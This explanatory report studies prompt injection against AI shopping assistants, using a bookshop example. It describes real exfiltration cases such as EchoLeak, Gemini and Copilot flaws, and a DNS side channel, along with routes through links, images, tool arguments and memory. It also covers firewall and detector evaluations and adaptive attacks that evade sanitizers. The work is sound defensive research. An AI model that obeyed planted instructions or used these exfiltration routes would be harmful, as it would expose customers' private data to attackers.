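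| Test material | Llama Guard 3 (8B), recall | Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B), recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 97.4% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 47.3% | 73.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password (Gandalf) | 26.3% | 44.7% |
| Prompt injections (HackaPrompt) | 8.4% | 17.8% |

Recall is lower for attacks that have less to do with harmful subject matter. The password test is probably the closest to the bookshop's problem, because a password, like an address, is harmless text that the attacker has no right to see. But attackers in such a test type their requests directly, whereas a planted review reaches the model mixed in with other people's reviews of a novel.

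Addagada's own detector showed roughly the opposite pattern, flagging 99.5% of the HackaPrompt injections but 87.4% of HarmBench requests, fewer than Llama Guard 3. When a long, harmless passage came before the harmful instruction, it flagged only 18.1% of 94 cases, against 55.3% for Llama Guard 3. The sample is small, but an attacker who writes book reviews can easily put a few harmless paragraphs before the instruction.

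Pillar Security notes that some product pages advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether that covers jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some combination. The bookshop would need a separate figure for indirect injection, preferably from a test that hides, in ordinary reviews, polite requests for data the assistant is allowed to use.

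## How personal data gets out of the tool

When the model follows a planted instruction, the attacker still has to receive the data. The bookshop's assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions for theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them would stop this kind of theft.

The first two conditions are hard for the shop to remove. It could leave out the delivery address when a customer asks for a novel, but it needs her purchases to make a personal recommendation, and they include the epilepsy guide. It could also leave out the reviews, which would make its recommendations somewhat worse, but publishers' descriptions would still bring in text from outside. The third condition is easier to remove, because a customer who wants a novel rarely needs a link to another website.

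Vendors usually act on the third condition too. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took. These fixes leave the model as easy to manipulate as before, and Willison warns that a tool can send data out in almost limitless ways.

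### The visible answer

The simplest way for personal data to leak is through the answer the tool displays. In a direct injection, the attacker can read that answer himself. In an indirect injection, only the customer sees it, so the attacker gains nothing unless the answer is sent elsewhere, for example because her shopping agent copies it to another service. Someone who sees her recommendations might also infer personal information from them, a risk that the section on outbound checks covers.

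An attacker can also use the answer to persuade the customer to hand over data herself. *The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes such a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains activity logs to Google's cloud customers. An outsider could send a request to a customer's public service with instructions in the field that normally identifies the visitor's browser. The service copied the field into its log. When the customer asked Gemini to explain the entry, the summary included a link to a phishing page, which imitates a genuine page to collect passwords. An attacker could plant a review that makes the bookshop's assistant show a similar link, and so obtain a password that the assistant never had.

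### Links and images

A web address can carry data because the part after the site's name can contain almost any text, and the site's server can record the whole address when a browser requests it. An attacker could use a planted review to tell the assistant to add a link whose address ends with the customer's postcode and the title of the epilepsy guide. She would see only the link's label, but if she clicked it, the attacker could read both items in the server's log. If the assistant added an image with the same data in its address, she wouldn't need to click, because the browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears.

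The documented case most similar to an attack on a recommendation tool used a link. A feature of Google's Gemini read users' past searches to personalise its answers, much as the bookshop's assistant uses past purchases. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* explains how a malicious web page could make a visitor's browser start Google searches she hadn't typed. The page interrupted each search after Google had added it to her history but before the results loaded.

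Tenable put searches containing instructions into the user's search history. When she next talked to Gemini, the model followed the instructions as if she had written them and produced a link whose address contained her saved information, which could include her name, location, preferences and past activities. Gemini did not process searches that were too long, so Tenable split the instructions over several. Adding many such searches to the history made the attack more reliable against people who search a lot.

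The user had to visit the malicious page and later click the link, so many attempts would fail. But the case shows that an outsider can sometimes add text to a customer's own record. The bookshop's purchase history is fairly safe from this, since adding to it costs money. If the shop also used a customer's past searches on its site, another website might be able to plant text in that search history.

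EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read an employee's email, files and chats. An attacker could exploit it without the employee clicking anything. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, written for Aim Labs, the research group that discovered it. The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot put the most sensitive item it can find into the address of an image.

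Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past them one after another:

- A classifier was supposed to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. It missed the email, which never mentioned AI and addressed its instructions to the human recipient.
- Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but it did not recognise an alternative way of writing them.
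- The browser could load images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address it received, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.
- Copilot normally names its sources. The email asked the recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot obeyed.

The attacker also needed Copilot to retrieve the email. Aim Labs repeated the instructions under headings on different workplace topics, such as leave of absence, so that many questions would retrieve the email. Someone attacking a bookshop's recommendation tool could similarly post reviews of many novels.

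Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from an untrusted sender made the model use data that the sender had no right to see. He considers the main warning sign to be that the email refers to information outside the email. This sign may be useful at the bookshop too, since someone writing a genuine review has no reason to mention the reader's address.

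Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed its fix in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. Aim Labs demonstrated the attack, but nobody is known to have used it on a real victim, and Willison's list includes demonstrations on production systems from 2023. The main novelty was that the victim did not have to click a link or direct the assistant to a malicious page.

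### The arguments of a tool call

When an agent calls a tool, it fills in arguments, such as the postcode for a delivery estimate. Whoever runs the tool can read these arguments, but the customer often can't because many apps show only the final answer.

Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a theft that used Gemini's ability to open web pages, after Google had restricted links and images in its answers. An injected instruction made Gemini request a page from the attacker's server, with the user's saved information and location in the address. Gemini rejected a first, plainly worded attempt as suspicious. A feature that displays Gemini's reasoning then showed the format of its internal browsing commands, and an instruction in that format worked.

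The security company Varonis reported a similar route in Microsoft's Copilot Personal in January 2026 and named it Reprompt. The victim clicked a genuine Copilot link that contained the attacker's prompt. Copilot then put personal details in the web addresses it requested from the attacker's server, and the server replied with further instructions. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first request, so the attacker used the prompt to make Copilot send each request twice.

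Two studies from August 2026 measured how readily models put personal data into arguments. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models prepare background for a product offer, a task similar to the bookshop's. The context contained an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In most sessions it also contained an attacker's memo claiming that the offer required these details. Five models each completed 24 sessions under four privacy rules.

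| Privacy rule in the prompt | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 |

Stricter rules helped, but models still leaked data in 40 of the 90 sessions that had a rule. When a model leaked anything, it leaked an average of 3.25 of the four profile details. The effect of the rules also depended on the model. Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek V4 models leaked nothing, while three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) leaked data in 8 of 18 sessions. A bookshop that tests its privacy rule on one model would need to test it again before switching to another.

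Overall leak rates for individual models ranged from 20.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's figure is probably too low, because the software could read the arguments in only 14 of its 24 responses and counted the other ten as no leak. Of the 120 sessions, 20 had no memo, only empty fields for the details, so some of the leaks may have happened without an attack. The researchers captured every call on their own machine and sent nothing to an outside service.

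The models' accompanying text did not reliably show what they had put in the arguments. Dong and colleagues searched the responses for wording about exceptions to the rule and found none in the 26 sessions where the DeepSeek models leaked data. A check that reads only the text shown to the customer could miss such leaks.

In the other study, the attacker supplies the tool itself. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write names and descriptions for malicious tools. The descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the agent's work and imply that it needs the user's prompt or chat history to function properly. In simulations, agents chose the malicious tool in 86% to 92% of cases, depending on which data it targeted. They passed on users' prompts almost word for word. Their copies of chat histories were less exact, with an average similarity score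 of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect copy.

This attack works only if someone installs the malicious tool, which is harder to arrange than posting a review. The bookshop is at risk if its developer adds an outside tool, such as one that estimates delivery times, after checking only that the estimates are right.

### Shared records and stored memory

An assistant that can write to a record can leak data to anyone who can open that record. Willison's example is a tool that connects AI agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could post instructions in a public comment. An agent with access to the victim's private projects could follow them and copy private material into a proposed change that the attacker can read. A rule against contacting outside websites would not prevent this, because everything stays on GitHub.

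In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported a similar flaw in Gemini. The attack began with a calendar invitation whose description contained instructions that had no effect until the user asked Gemini about her schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could often open. The bookshop would face the same risk if its assistant could add notes to an order, because an outside seller who ships the book may read them.

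Some assistants store facts about a user in memory for later conversations, and normally only the assistant and the user can read them. An injection that copies the customer's hospital appointment into memory does not leak it immediately, but makes it available in every later chat, including one in which the assistant reads another planted review and shows a link. Memory can also preserve the attacker's instruction, as the search history did in Gemini, so the leak may happen long after the text arrived. Deleting the malicious review would not remove a copy that the assistant had already saved.

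### Side channels

A side channel is a function that can carry data even though it was not designed to send messages. Check Point, another security company, reported one in ChatGPT in March 2026. ChatGPT can run code in an isolated environment, which OpenAI had cut off from ordinary internet access. The environment could still look up domain names, which is how computers find a website's numerical address.

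A DNS lookup can reach a server that belongs to the domain's owner. Code in the environment could therefore split a user's messages or files into small pieces and look up names that each contained one piece. The attacker only had to read the list of requested names. The bookshop's assistant does not run code, so data cannot leak this way unless the developer adds that ability, for example to draw charts of a customer's reading.

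### How close the cases are to a recommendation tool

The seven product flaws below were all in general or workplace assistants. None was in a tool built to recommend products, although Gemini's search personalisation is close to being one.

| Flaw | Reported by | Fix | Real misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ravia | Microsoft, May 2025 | No customers affected, according to Microsoft |
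| Gemini search personalisation | Tenable | Google withdrew the vulnerable model, 2025 | None mentioned |
| Gemini browsing tool | Tenable | Google blocked the route, 2025 | None mentioned |
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Tenable | Google removed links from log summaries, 2025 | None mentioned |
| Gemini and calendar invitations | Miggo | Google, by January 2026 | None mentioned |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Varonis | Microsoft, January 2026 | None known |
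| ChatGPT code environment | Check Point | OpenAI, February 2026 | None known |

Willison's list of 17 products, which includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, doesn't include a shop's recommendation tool either. This is only weak evidence that such tools are safe, because security researchers have good reason to concentrate on assistants with millions of users. Google, for example, paid Tenable a bounty for the search personalisation flaw. A small shop may have nobody looking for flaws in its assistant, and a customer whose data leaked through an image address would probably never know.

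### Which data models disclose and which they withhold

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model follows an attacker's instruction to send out personal data, which the product flaws don't show. The tests used a fictional bank's assistant in AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, whose banking section has 11 tools and 16 customer tasks, such as paying a bill. While working on a task, the agent read a planted message, written as if it came from the customer, with a request to email some of her data to an outside address before continuing.

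The message came in four versions. One asked for ordinary personal data, such as the account balance and address, and another asked only for the password. The other two asked for the password plus one or two ordinary items. Alizadeh and colleagues ran all 64 combinations of task and message on six models from 2023 to 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70B) and Llama 4 (17B). They counted an attack as successful if any sensitive item leaked.

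On average, the attack succeeded in around 20% of cases against most models and 40% against Llama 4, but the rate varied widely with the kind of data requested. The version that did not ask for a password succeeded in 93% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama 4. The version that asked only for the password failed every time against every model except Llama 4.

When the message asked for the password and one ordinary item, models often disclosed the ordinary item but withheld the password. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 disclosed the password, in 18.75% and 12.5% of cases respectively. When the message asked for a second ordinary item as well, four of the six models leaked the password at least occasionally. A broader test with other highly sensitive data, such as passport and card numbers, gave similar results.

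Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably explains the refusals. If so, the bookshop can't expect much help from it. A list of twelve books doesn't look like a secret, so a model trained to protect passwords may still reveal the title of an epilepsy guide.

With GPT-4o, attacks also succeeded more often when the customer had asked for account or profile information than when she wanted to make a payment. The bookshop's customer may therefore be at greater risk when she asks where her parcel is than when she asks for a novel. Attacks worked slightly better when the planted message correctly named both the customer and the model, succeeding 16.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% when it named neither. An attacker who posts a public review usually couldn't include the customer's name, because he doesn't know who will read it.

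The rates may overstate how much data would reach a thief. The scoring code for the broader test counts an item as leaked if it appears in the agent's output or in the tool logs, so some attacks counted as successful may have revealed data only in answers that the customer alone would have seen.

The researchers also tested four defences on GPT-4o, first with the 16 original tasks and then with a larger set of 48. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished when nobody was attacking it.

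| Defence | Attack success, 16 tasks | Tasks completed, 16 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks | Tasks completed, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 87.5% | 11.4% | 81.2% |
| Markers around tool results | 7.0% | 78.8% | 10.3% | 73.1% |
| Repeating the customer's request | 0% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 79.1% |
| Limiting the agent to the tools it needs | 3.1% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 83.3% |
| Injection detector | 0% | 43.8% | 1.5% | 47.9% |

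The small set's sixteen tasks are too few for firm conclusions. Repeating the customer's request stopped every attack in that set but let through 7.3% of attacks in the larger one. Limiting the tools worked best on the larger set, stopping nearly all the attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. This defence would protect a bookshop assistant that shows links less, because the data can leave in the answer without a tool call.

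The detector, a small classifier from the company Protect AI, was the only one of the four defences designed to recognise attacks. It stopped almost all the leaks in both sets, but with it in place the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. The detector stops the agent whenever it flags a tool's output as an attack, so a false alarm leaves an honest customer without an answer.

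## How an LLM firewall checks what goes into the model

The most common job of an LLM firewall is to check text before the model reads it. The detector that roughly halved the number of tasks the bank assistant completed does this job. Firewalls use four main methods: pattern rules, a small trained classifier, a second language model that acts as a judge, and a sanitizer that rewrites the text. Each method works only on the text that the developer sends through it.

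### Where the check sits

A firewall on the bookshop's chat box checks the customer's request for a train novel, finds nothing wrong and lets it through. The shop's software fetches the planted review separately, so a firewall that covers only the chat box would miss it even with a perfect detector.

Some guidance makes this gap easy to overlook. *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, part of an AI governance framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists prompt injection detection under user input. For material the system will retrieve later, the listed control is to remove private data before an outside service processes it. FINOS adds that developers should ideally monitor all interactions between components, but a team that followed the list item by item could leave the reviews unchecked for prompt injection.

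To close the gap, the developer runs a separate check on every page, review and tool result before adding it to the model's context. The bookshop can check a review once, when someone posts it, and save the result. It has to check a courier's delivery estimate or a live web page while the customer waits.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule compares a text with a list of suspicious words and phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. The firewall blocks the text if anything matches. This check takes almost no compute because it needs no language model. FINOS considers such rules effective for well-defined patterns like email addresses, but less effective against subtle injections.

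In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a simple rule set as a lower bound for more advanced detectors. On ordinary test material, the rules raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of attacks. They also flagged 22.9% of harmless prompts about security topics. A vendor's longer list of phrases would catch more attacks, but an attacker can choose other words, and an honest review of a book on AI security may be flagged for quoting phrases on the list.

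### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a small model that developers train on examples of attacks and harmless texts. For a text *x* it returns a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the firewall blocks the text if

*s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the best F1 score on a separate set of examples. F1 combines recall *R* with precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that really are attacks:

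F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Classifiers are fast. Addagada reports 11.6 milliseconds per text for the author's own classifier and 387 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3 (8B), a much larger model, on the same graphics card. Checking 20 reviews one after another would take about a quarter of a second with the classifier and nearly eight seconds with Llama Guard.

Addagada's classifier processes only the first 256 tokens of a text, so an attacker could evade it by putting the instruction at the end of a long review. A firewall can split long texts into overlapping pieces and check each one, but this takes more time and creates more chances for a false alarm.

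### A language model as judge

A firewall can also use a second language model to check whether a text contains an injection. The developer can give this model the customer's request along with the text, whereas most small classifiers don't receive the request. The model can then avoid flagging a returns page full of commands when the customer has asked how to return a book. It outputs a verdict, often a single word such as "safe" or "unsafe". This check requires an extra language model call for every text.

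Safety judges can react too strongly to a single phrase. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to several judges a little at a time. Some judges jumped from low suspicion to near certainty when words such as "credit card details" appeared, and moving those words within the prompt could reverse the verdict. Lek and colleagues attribute this to the usual training, which focuses on predicting a single verdict word and so encourages shortcuts.

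Their own judge, LLaDA-Guard, compares how probable the text is under each of the two labels:

*s*(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe)

A score above zero means "unsafe". The check was tested on harmful content, not on injections, so its value to the bookshop is unproven.

Any judge also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can address instructions to it. Buono's 2022 counterexample did exactly that.

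### Sanitizers

A sanitizer uses a language model to rewrite the retrieved text without the suspected instructions. It receives the text and the customer's request, and the assistant reads only the rewritten version. At the bookshop, the sanitizer would remove the passage addressed to the assistant from the planted review and keep the comments on the novel. If it mistook harmless text for an instruction, it might remove one sentence of a review, while a detector would block the whole text.

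This method is slower because the model has to write out everything it keeps. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that their sanitizer used 2.67 times as many output tokens as an agent without a defence. A sanitizer can also leave an injection in place or remove something the customer needs. PromptArmor, a related defence, uses a language model to find the injection and then an ordinary program to cut out the matching passage.

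### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector's alarms are unreliable. Suppose a large shop's firewall checks 1,000,000 texts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 attacks and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless texts, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the day's 10,094 alarms are real, or fewer than 1 in 100.

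| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 95 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 8.7% |

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% still leaves more than ten false alarms for every real one. If *π* is the share of texts that are attacks and *f* is the false positive rate, then

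precision = *Rπ* / (*Rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Because attacks are so rare (*π* is tiny), better recall barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would raise only five more real alarms, and the 9,999 false ones would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for their own classifiers. With nine harmless texts for every attack, 89.3% of the best classifier's alarms would be real. With 999, which they consider more realistic, the share would drop to 7.0%.

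False alarms also add up within a single request. If the assistant reads 20 reviews and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of requests will contain at least one. At 0.1%, about 2% will.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the firewall does next. If it stops the whole answer, as the detector in the bank tests did, nearly one customer in five gets no recommendation. If it drops only the flagged review and lets the assistant read the other 19, the customer will probably notice nothing. A false alarm on the customer's own message is harder to work around, because it leaves the assistant with no request to answer.

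The five missed attacks could do more damage than their number suggests, because a single planted review can reach many customers.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

The 1% in this calculation is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely with the kind of prompt. Shire and Kim's best classifier, which they trained from Microsoft's small DeBERTa-v3 model, reached an F1 of 0.988 and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31.4% of another 872 harmless prompts, which they chose from public collections because they touched on security, system prompts or similar topics.

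Adjusting the threshold didn't solve this, because many of the wrong verdicts had high scores. In one training run, the classifier gave 32.1% of a wider set of difficult harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the 872 prompts. The lowest share flagged at that F1 was 22.6%, averaged over five training runs.

Shire and Kim retrained the classifier with 419 additional harmless examples that sounded like attacks. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts that the researchers had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A vendor could therefore almost eliminate false alarms in its own tests without reducing them much for its customers.

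The classifier flagged 59.1% of the requests that gave the model a role or used similar explicit commands, compared with 24.7% of the rest of the 872. Bookshop customers may well give the assistant a role or use such commands, for instance by asking it to imagine it is a librarian. Their messages would rarely also mention security, so the classifier would probably flag a smaller share of them.

The format of the text also affects what a detector flags. Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts in JSON, padded them with other text or gave them an official-sounding opening. The best classifier then flagged 81.1% of them, and a ready-made detector from Protect AI flagged 45.3%. These prompts already touched on security, so the figures don't predict how often a detector would flag ordinary reviews. But tool results often arrive as JSON, and a detector tested only on chat messages may behave differently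 on them.

Another test set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of injections. Lek and colleagues ran eight safety judges on it. Granite Guardian's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. Lek and colleagues made LLaDA-Guard, so they have an interest in how its rivals perform.

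A low false alarm rate may also mean that a filter rarely detects injections. Llama Guard 3 flagged at most 0.9% of the NotInject prompts, but it missed most of the injections in Addagada's tests.

Tests of the same detector can give very different results. Addagada reports that Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught nearly all attacks on injection benchmarks but also flagged 96% of 208 harmless requests to agents. Shire and Kim found that it caught 36.9% of attacks and flagged 15.2% of their difficult harmless prompts. Addagada promotes a rival detector, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the tests used different material and perhaps different settings. A shop would need to test the detector on its own reviews and messages.

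### Disguised attacks

Wang (2026) wrote 250 attacks of ten types for *AttackEval* and ran them against three levels of filter in front of a simulated email assistant. The first level is a list of forbidden phrases. The second adds rules for role-play, signs of encoding and changes of topic, and the third adds an analysis of the text's purpose. An attack counts as successful if it passes the filter, whether or not a model would then obey it. The table shows six of the ten types.

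| Type of attack | Passes phrase list | Passes second level | Passes third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded or altered spelling | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Split over several messages | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| Flattery or promised reward | 64% | 52% | 48% |
| Emotional appeal | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| Direct order to ignore instructions | 36% | 24% | 24% |
| New persona for the model | 68% | 28% | 12% |

Across all ten types, an average of 56% of attacks passed the first level and 36% passed the third. The strictest filter did well against new personas, which use recognisable phrases, and poorly against encoded text, which a language model can often decode when the filter can't. The bookshop could reject reviews with long encoded passages, because honest reviewers have no reason to write them, but it can't reject reviews for being emotional.

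The study has only 25 attacks of each type, so one attack changes a rate by four percentage points. The third level is supposed to include all the checks of the second, yet slightly more encoded attacks got past the third level than the second, which suggests an inconsistency in the simulation. Wang also gives a success rate of 97.6% for encoding combined with an emotional appeal, but this figure comes from a formula that includes a bonus for combining two methods, not from a test.

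Trained classifiers did much better against disguises they had seen before. In PIDS-Bench, the three that Shire and Kim trained caught between 96.5% and 98.8% of 405 attacks with swapped or invisible characters. The training material contained the same kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch new ones. Protect AI's detector caught 90.6% of the same 405 attacks, and PromptGuard 2 caught 32.4%.

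Neither test shows what the assistant does with a text that gets through. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured this for eight defences on 13 datasets, mostly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025. The injected tasks were to show a phishing link, promote a product, or falsely claim that the user's access had ended or the system had failed. None of them involved stealing data directly, although a phishing link can lead to theft, as in the Gemini Cloud Assist case.

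Geng and colleagues used three kinds of attack. The plain attack is the injected task with no disguise, and the combined attack adds several standard tricks. In the adaptive attack, a second language model rewrites the injection, for instance as an author's note, and keeps revising it. It makes the injection subtler if the defence catches it and more commanding if the assistant ignores it.

| Defence | Task score, no attack | Combined attack succeeds | Plain attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
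|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer (sanitizer) | 0.74 | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter (sanitizer) | 0.63 | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor (finds and cuts) | 0.74 | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 0.55 | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 0.66 | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.72 | 22% | 27% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker (detector) | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

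The task score averages several measures of answer quality, with a maximum of 1. PISanitizer, the research group's own product, had the best results against fixed attacks without any loss of quality, but the adaptive attack beat it 86% of the time. Attention Tracker blocked nearly everything, including most legitimate tasks. The eighth defence, SecAlign++, retrains the model instead of filtering its input. The adaptive attack succeeded against it 21% of the time, and its task score without an attack was 0.58.

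Results also varied by setting. On WASP, a test with web pages, attacks succeeded 38% of the time with PISanitizer and 37% without any defence. This result is more worrying than the averages for a shop whose assistant reads outside pages.

None of the filters worked well when the planted text contained a false statement and no instruction. Without a defence, such text led to the attacker's chosen answer in 81% of cases. PIGuard left that figure unchanged and PISanitizer reduced it to 67%. Only Attention Tracker stopped nearly all of these attacks, but its task score on the same dataset was zero. A filter that looks for commands can't detect that a review gives the wrong address for the publisher's website.

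### The best results for a firewall

Bhagwatkar and colleagues make the strongest case for firewalls, in a study first published in October 2025 and later revised. Their agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They put two filters, each a language model with a fixed prompt, between the agent and its tools.

The first filter, the minimizer, edits tool arguments before they reach the tool. It receives them with the user's request and a description of the tool, and removes whatever the tool doesn't need. If the bookshop's assistant asked a courier for a delivery estimate, the minimizer should keep the postcode and remove the title of the epilepsy guide. The sanitizer then cleans the tool's result before the agent reads it.

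On AgentDojo, the test environment that also supplied the fictional bank, the two filters and four simpler defences performed as follows:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Markers around tool results | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
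| Limiting the agent's tools | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimizer and sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The sanitizer stopped every attack and increased the number of tasks the agent completed under attack. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 83.0% to 74.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that repeatedly failed with the sanitizer in place. They found that it had removed necessary information in two of them, and attributed the other seven failures to the agent's own mistakes.

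The minimizer helped mainly when an attacker tried to extract personal data, which is the risk the bookshop faces. But it also removed details that legitimate tasks needed, and adding it to the sanitizer didn't improve security in this test. The minimizer doesn't inspect the answer that the customer sees, so a link in that answer needs an outbound check, which the next section covers.

A second benchmark, τ-bench, resembles a shop more closely because the agent handles longer conversations with users. The researchers added attacks that tried to steal data. The sanitizer cut the attacks' success rate from 56.1% to zero. The agent also completed more ordinary tasks with the sanitizer (59.1%) than without it (51.7%). An injection detector stopped all the attacks too, but the agent then completed only 6.9% of its tasks.

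These results are impressive for a defence that needs no retraining and used the same prompt in every test. The sanitizer also worked when older models did the rewriting. It matched the attack success rate of zero reported for CaMeL, a stricter design covered in a later section, and completed more tasks. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues took CaMeL's figures from the CaMeL paper because they couldn't fully reproduce them.

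The abstract's claim of perfect security on all four benchmarks overstates the results. On Agent Security Bench, the sanitizer cut the attack success rate from 68.8% to 16.3%, and on InjecAgent, 0.3% of the basic attacks still worked. The defence also assumes that the user is honest, so it doesn't protect against someone who types an injection into the chat.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that their own high scores partly reflect weak tests. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaces information the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill. The agent then fails even if it ignores the attack. Some scoring rules are also too strict. One task asks the agent to message a colleague, and the benchmark marks the task as failed if the colleague receives more than one message, even when one of them is right. After the researchers fixed these problems,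 an agent without any defence completed 72.2% of its tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

Agent Security Bench has a more serious flaw. It counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a malicious tool, but it adds malicious tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hasn't chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, attack success without a defence dropped from 73.6% to 9.3%. The benchmark also gives full marks for calling the right tools in any order, so an agent can get a perfect score by calling every available tool.

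InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task at all. A filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score.

The attacks were also easy to recognise, often because they used fixed phrases or special formatting. A defence could catch these and still miss an injection written for a particular shop.

### The three-stage attack

To test the sanitizer harder, Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a three-stage attack, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The first stage uses AgentDojo's existing attacks. The second presents the injection as harmless background information about the document, sometimes next to an obvious decoy attack. In the third, a language model given information about the defence rewrites the injection up to ten times, using feedback from earlier attempts.

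They ran this on the part of AgentDojo that simulates the office chat program Slack. The first stage never got past the sanitizer. The second succeeded in 12.5% of cases and the third in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. The attack succeeded against PromptArmor in 75.5% of cases, with the second stage accounting for 64 percentage points. PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo had been 0.47%.

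Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the sanitizer held up better because it rewrites the whole text, whereas PromptArmor must find the exact passage to cut. This explanation seems plausible, and it favours rewriting over detection for reviews and web pages. But a 30% attack success rate is high for a defence that had stopped every attack in the standard test.

The third stage depends on learning whether an attempt worked, which a dishonest reviewer at the bookshop can do from his own account.

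## How an LLM firewall checks what comes out

An outbound filter is the part of an LLM firewall that checks answers and tool calls before they leave the system. It can stop a leak even if every input check has missed the injection, because it only has to recognise the data being leaked. If a planted review makes the bookshop's assistant add the customer's address to a link, the filter can find the address without having to identify the review as an attack.

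The shop has to hold back the whole answer, or at least every link and image, until the filter approves it. Many chat tools show an answer word by word as the model writes it, and an image's address can leak data as soon as it reaches the browser. The shop also has to hold back tool calls, because it can't retrieve a postcode once an outside server has received it.

### Finding personal data in an answer

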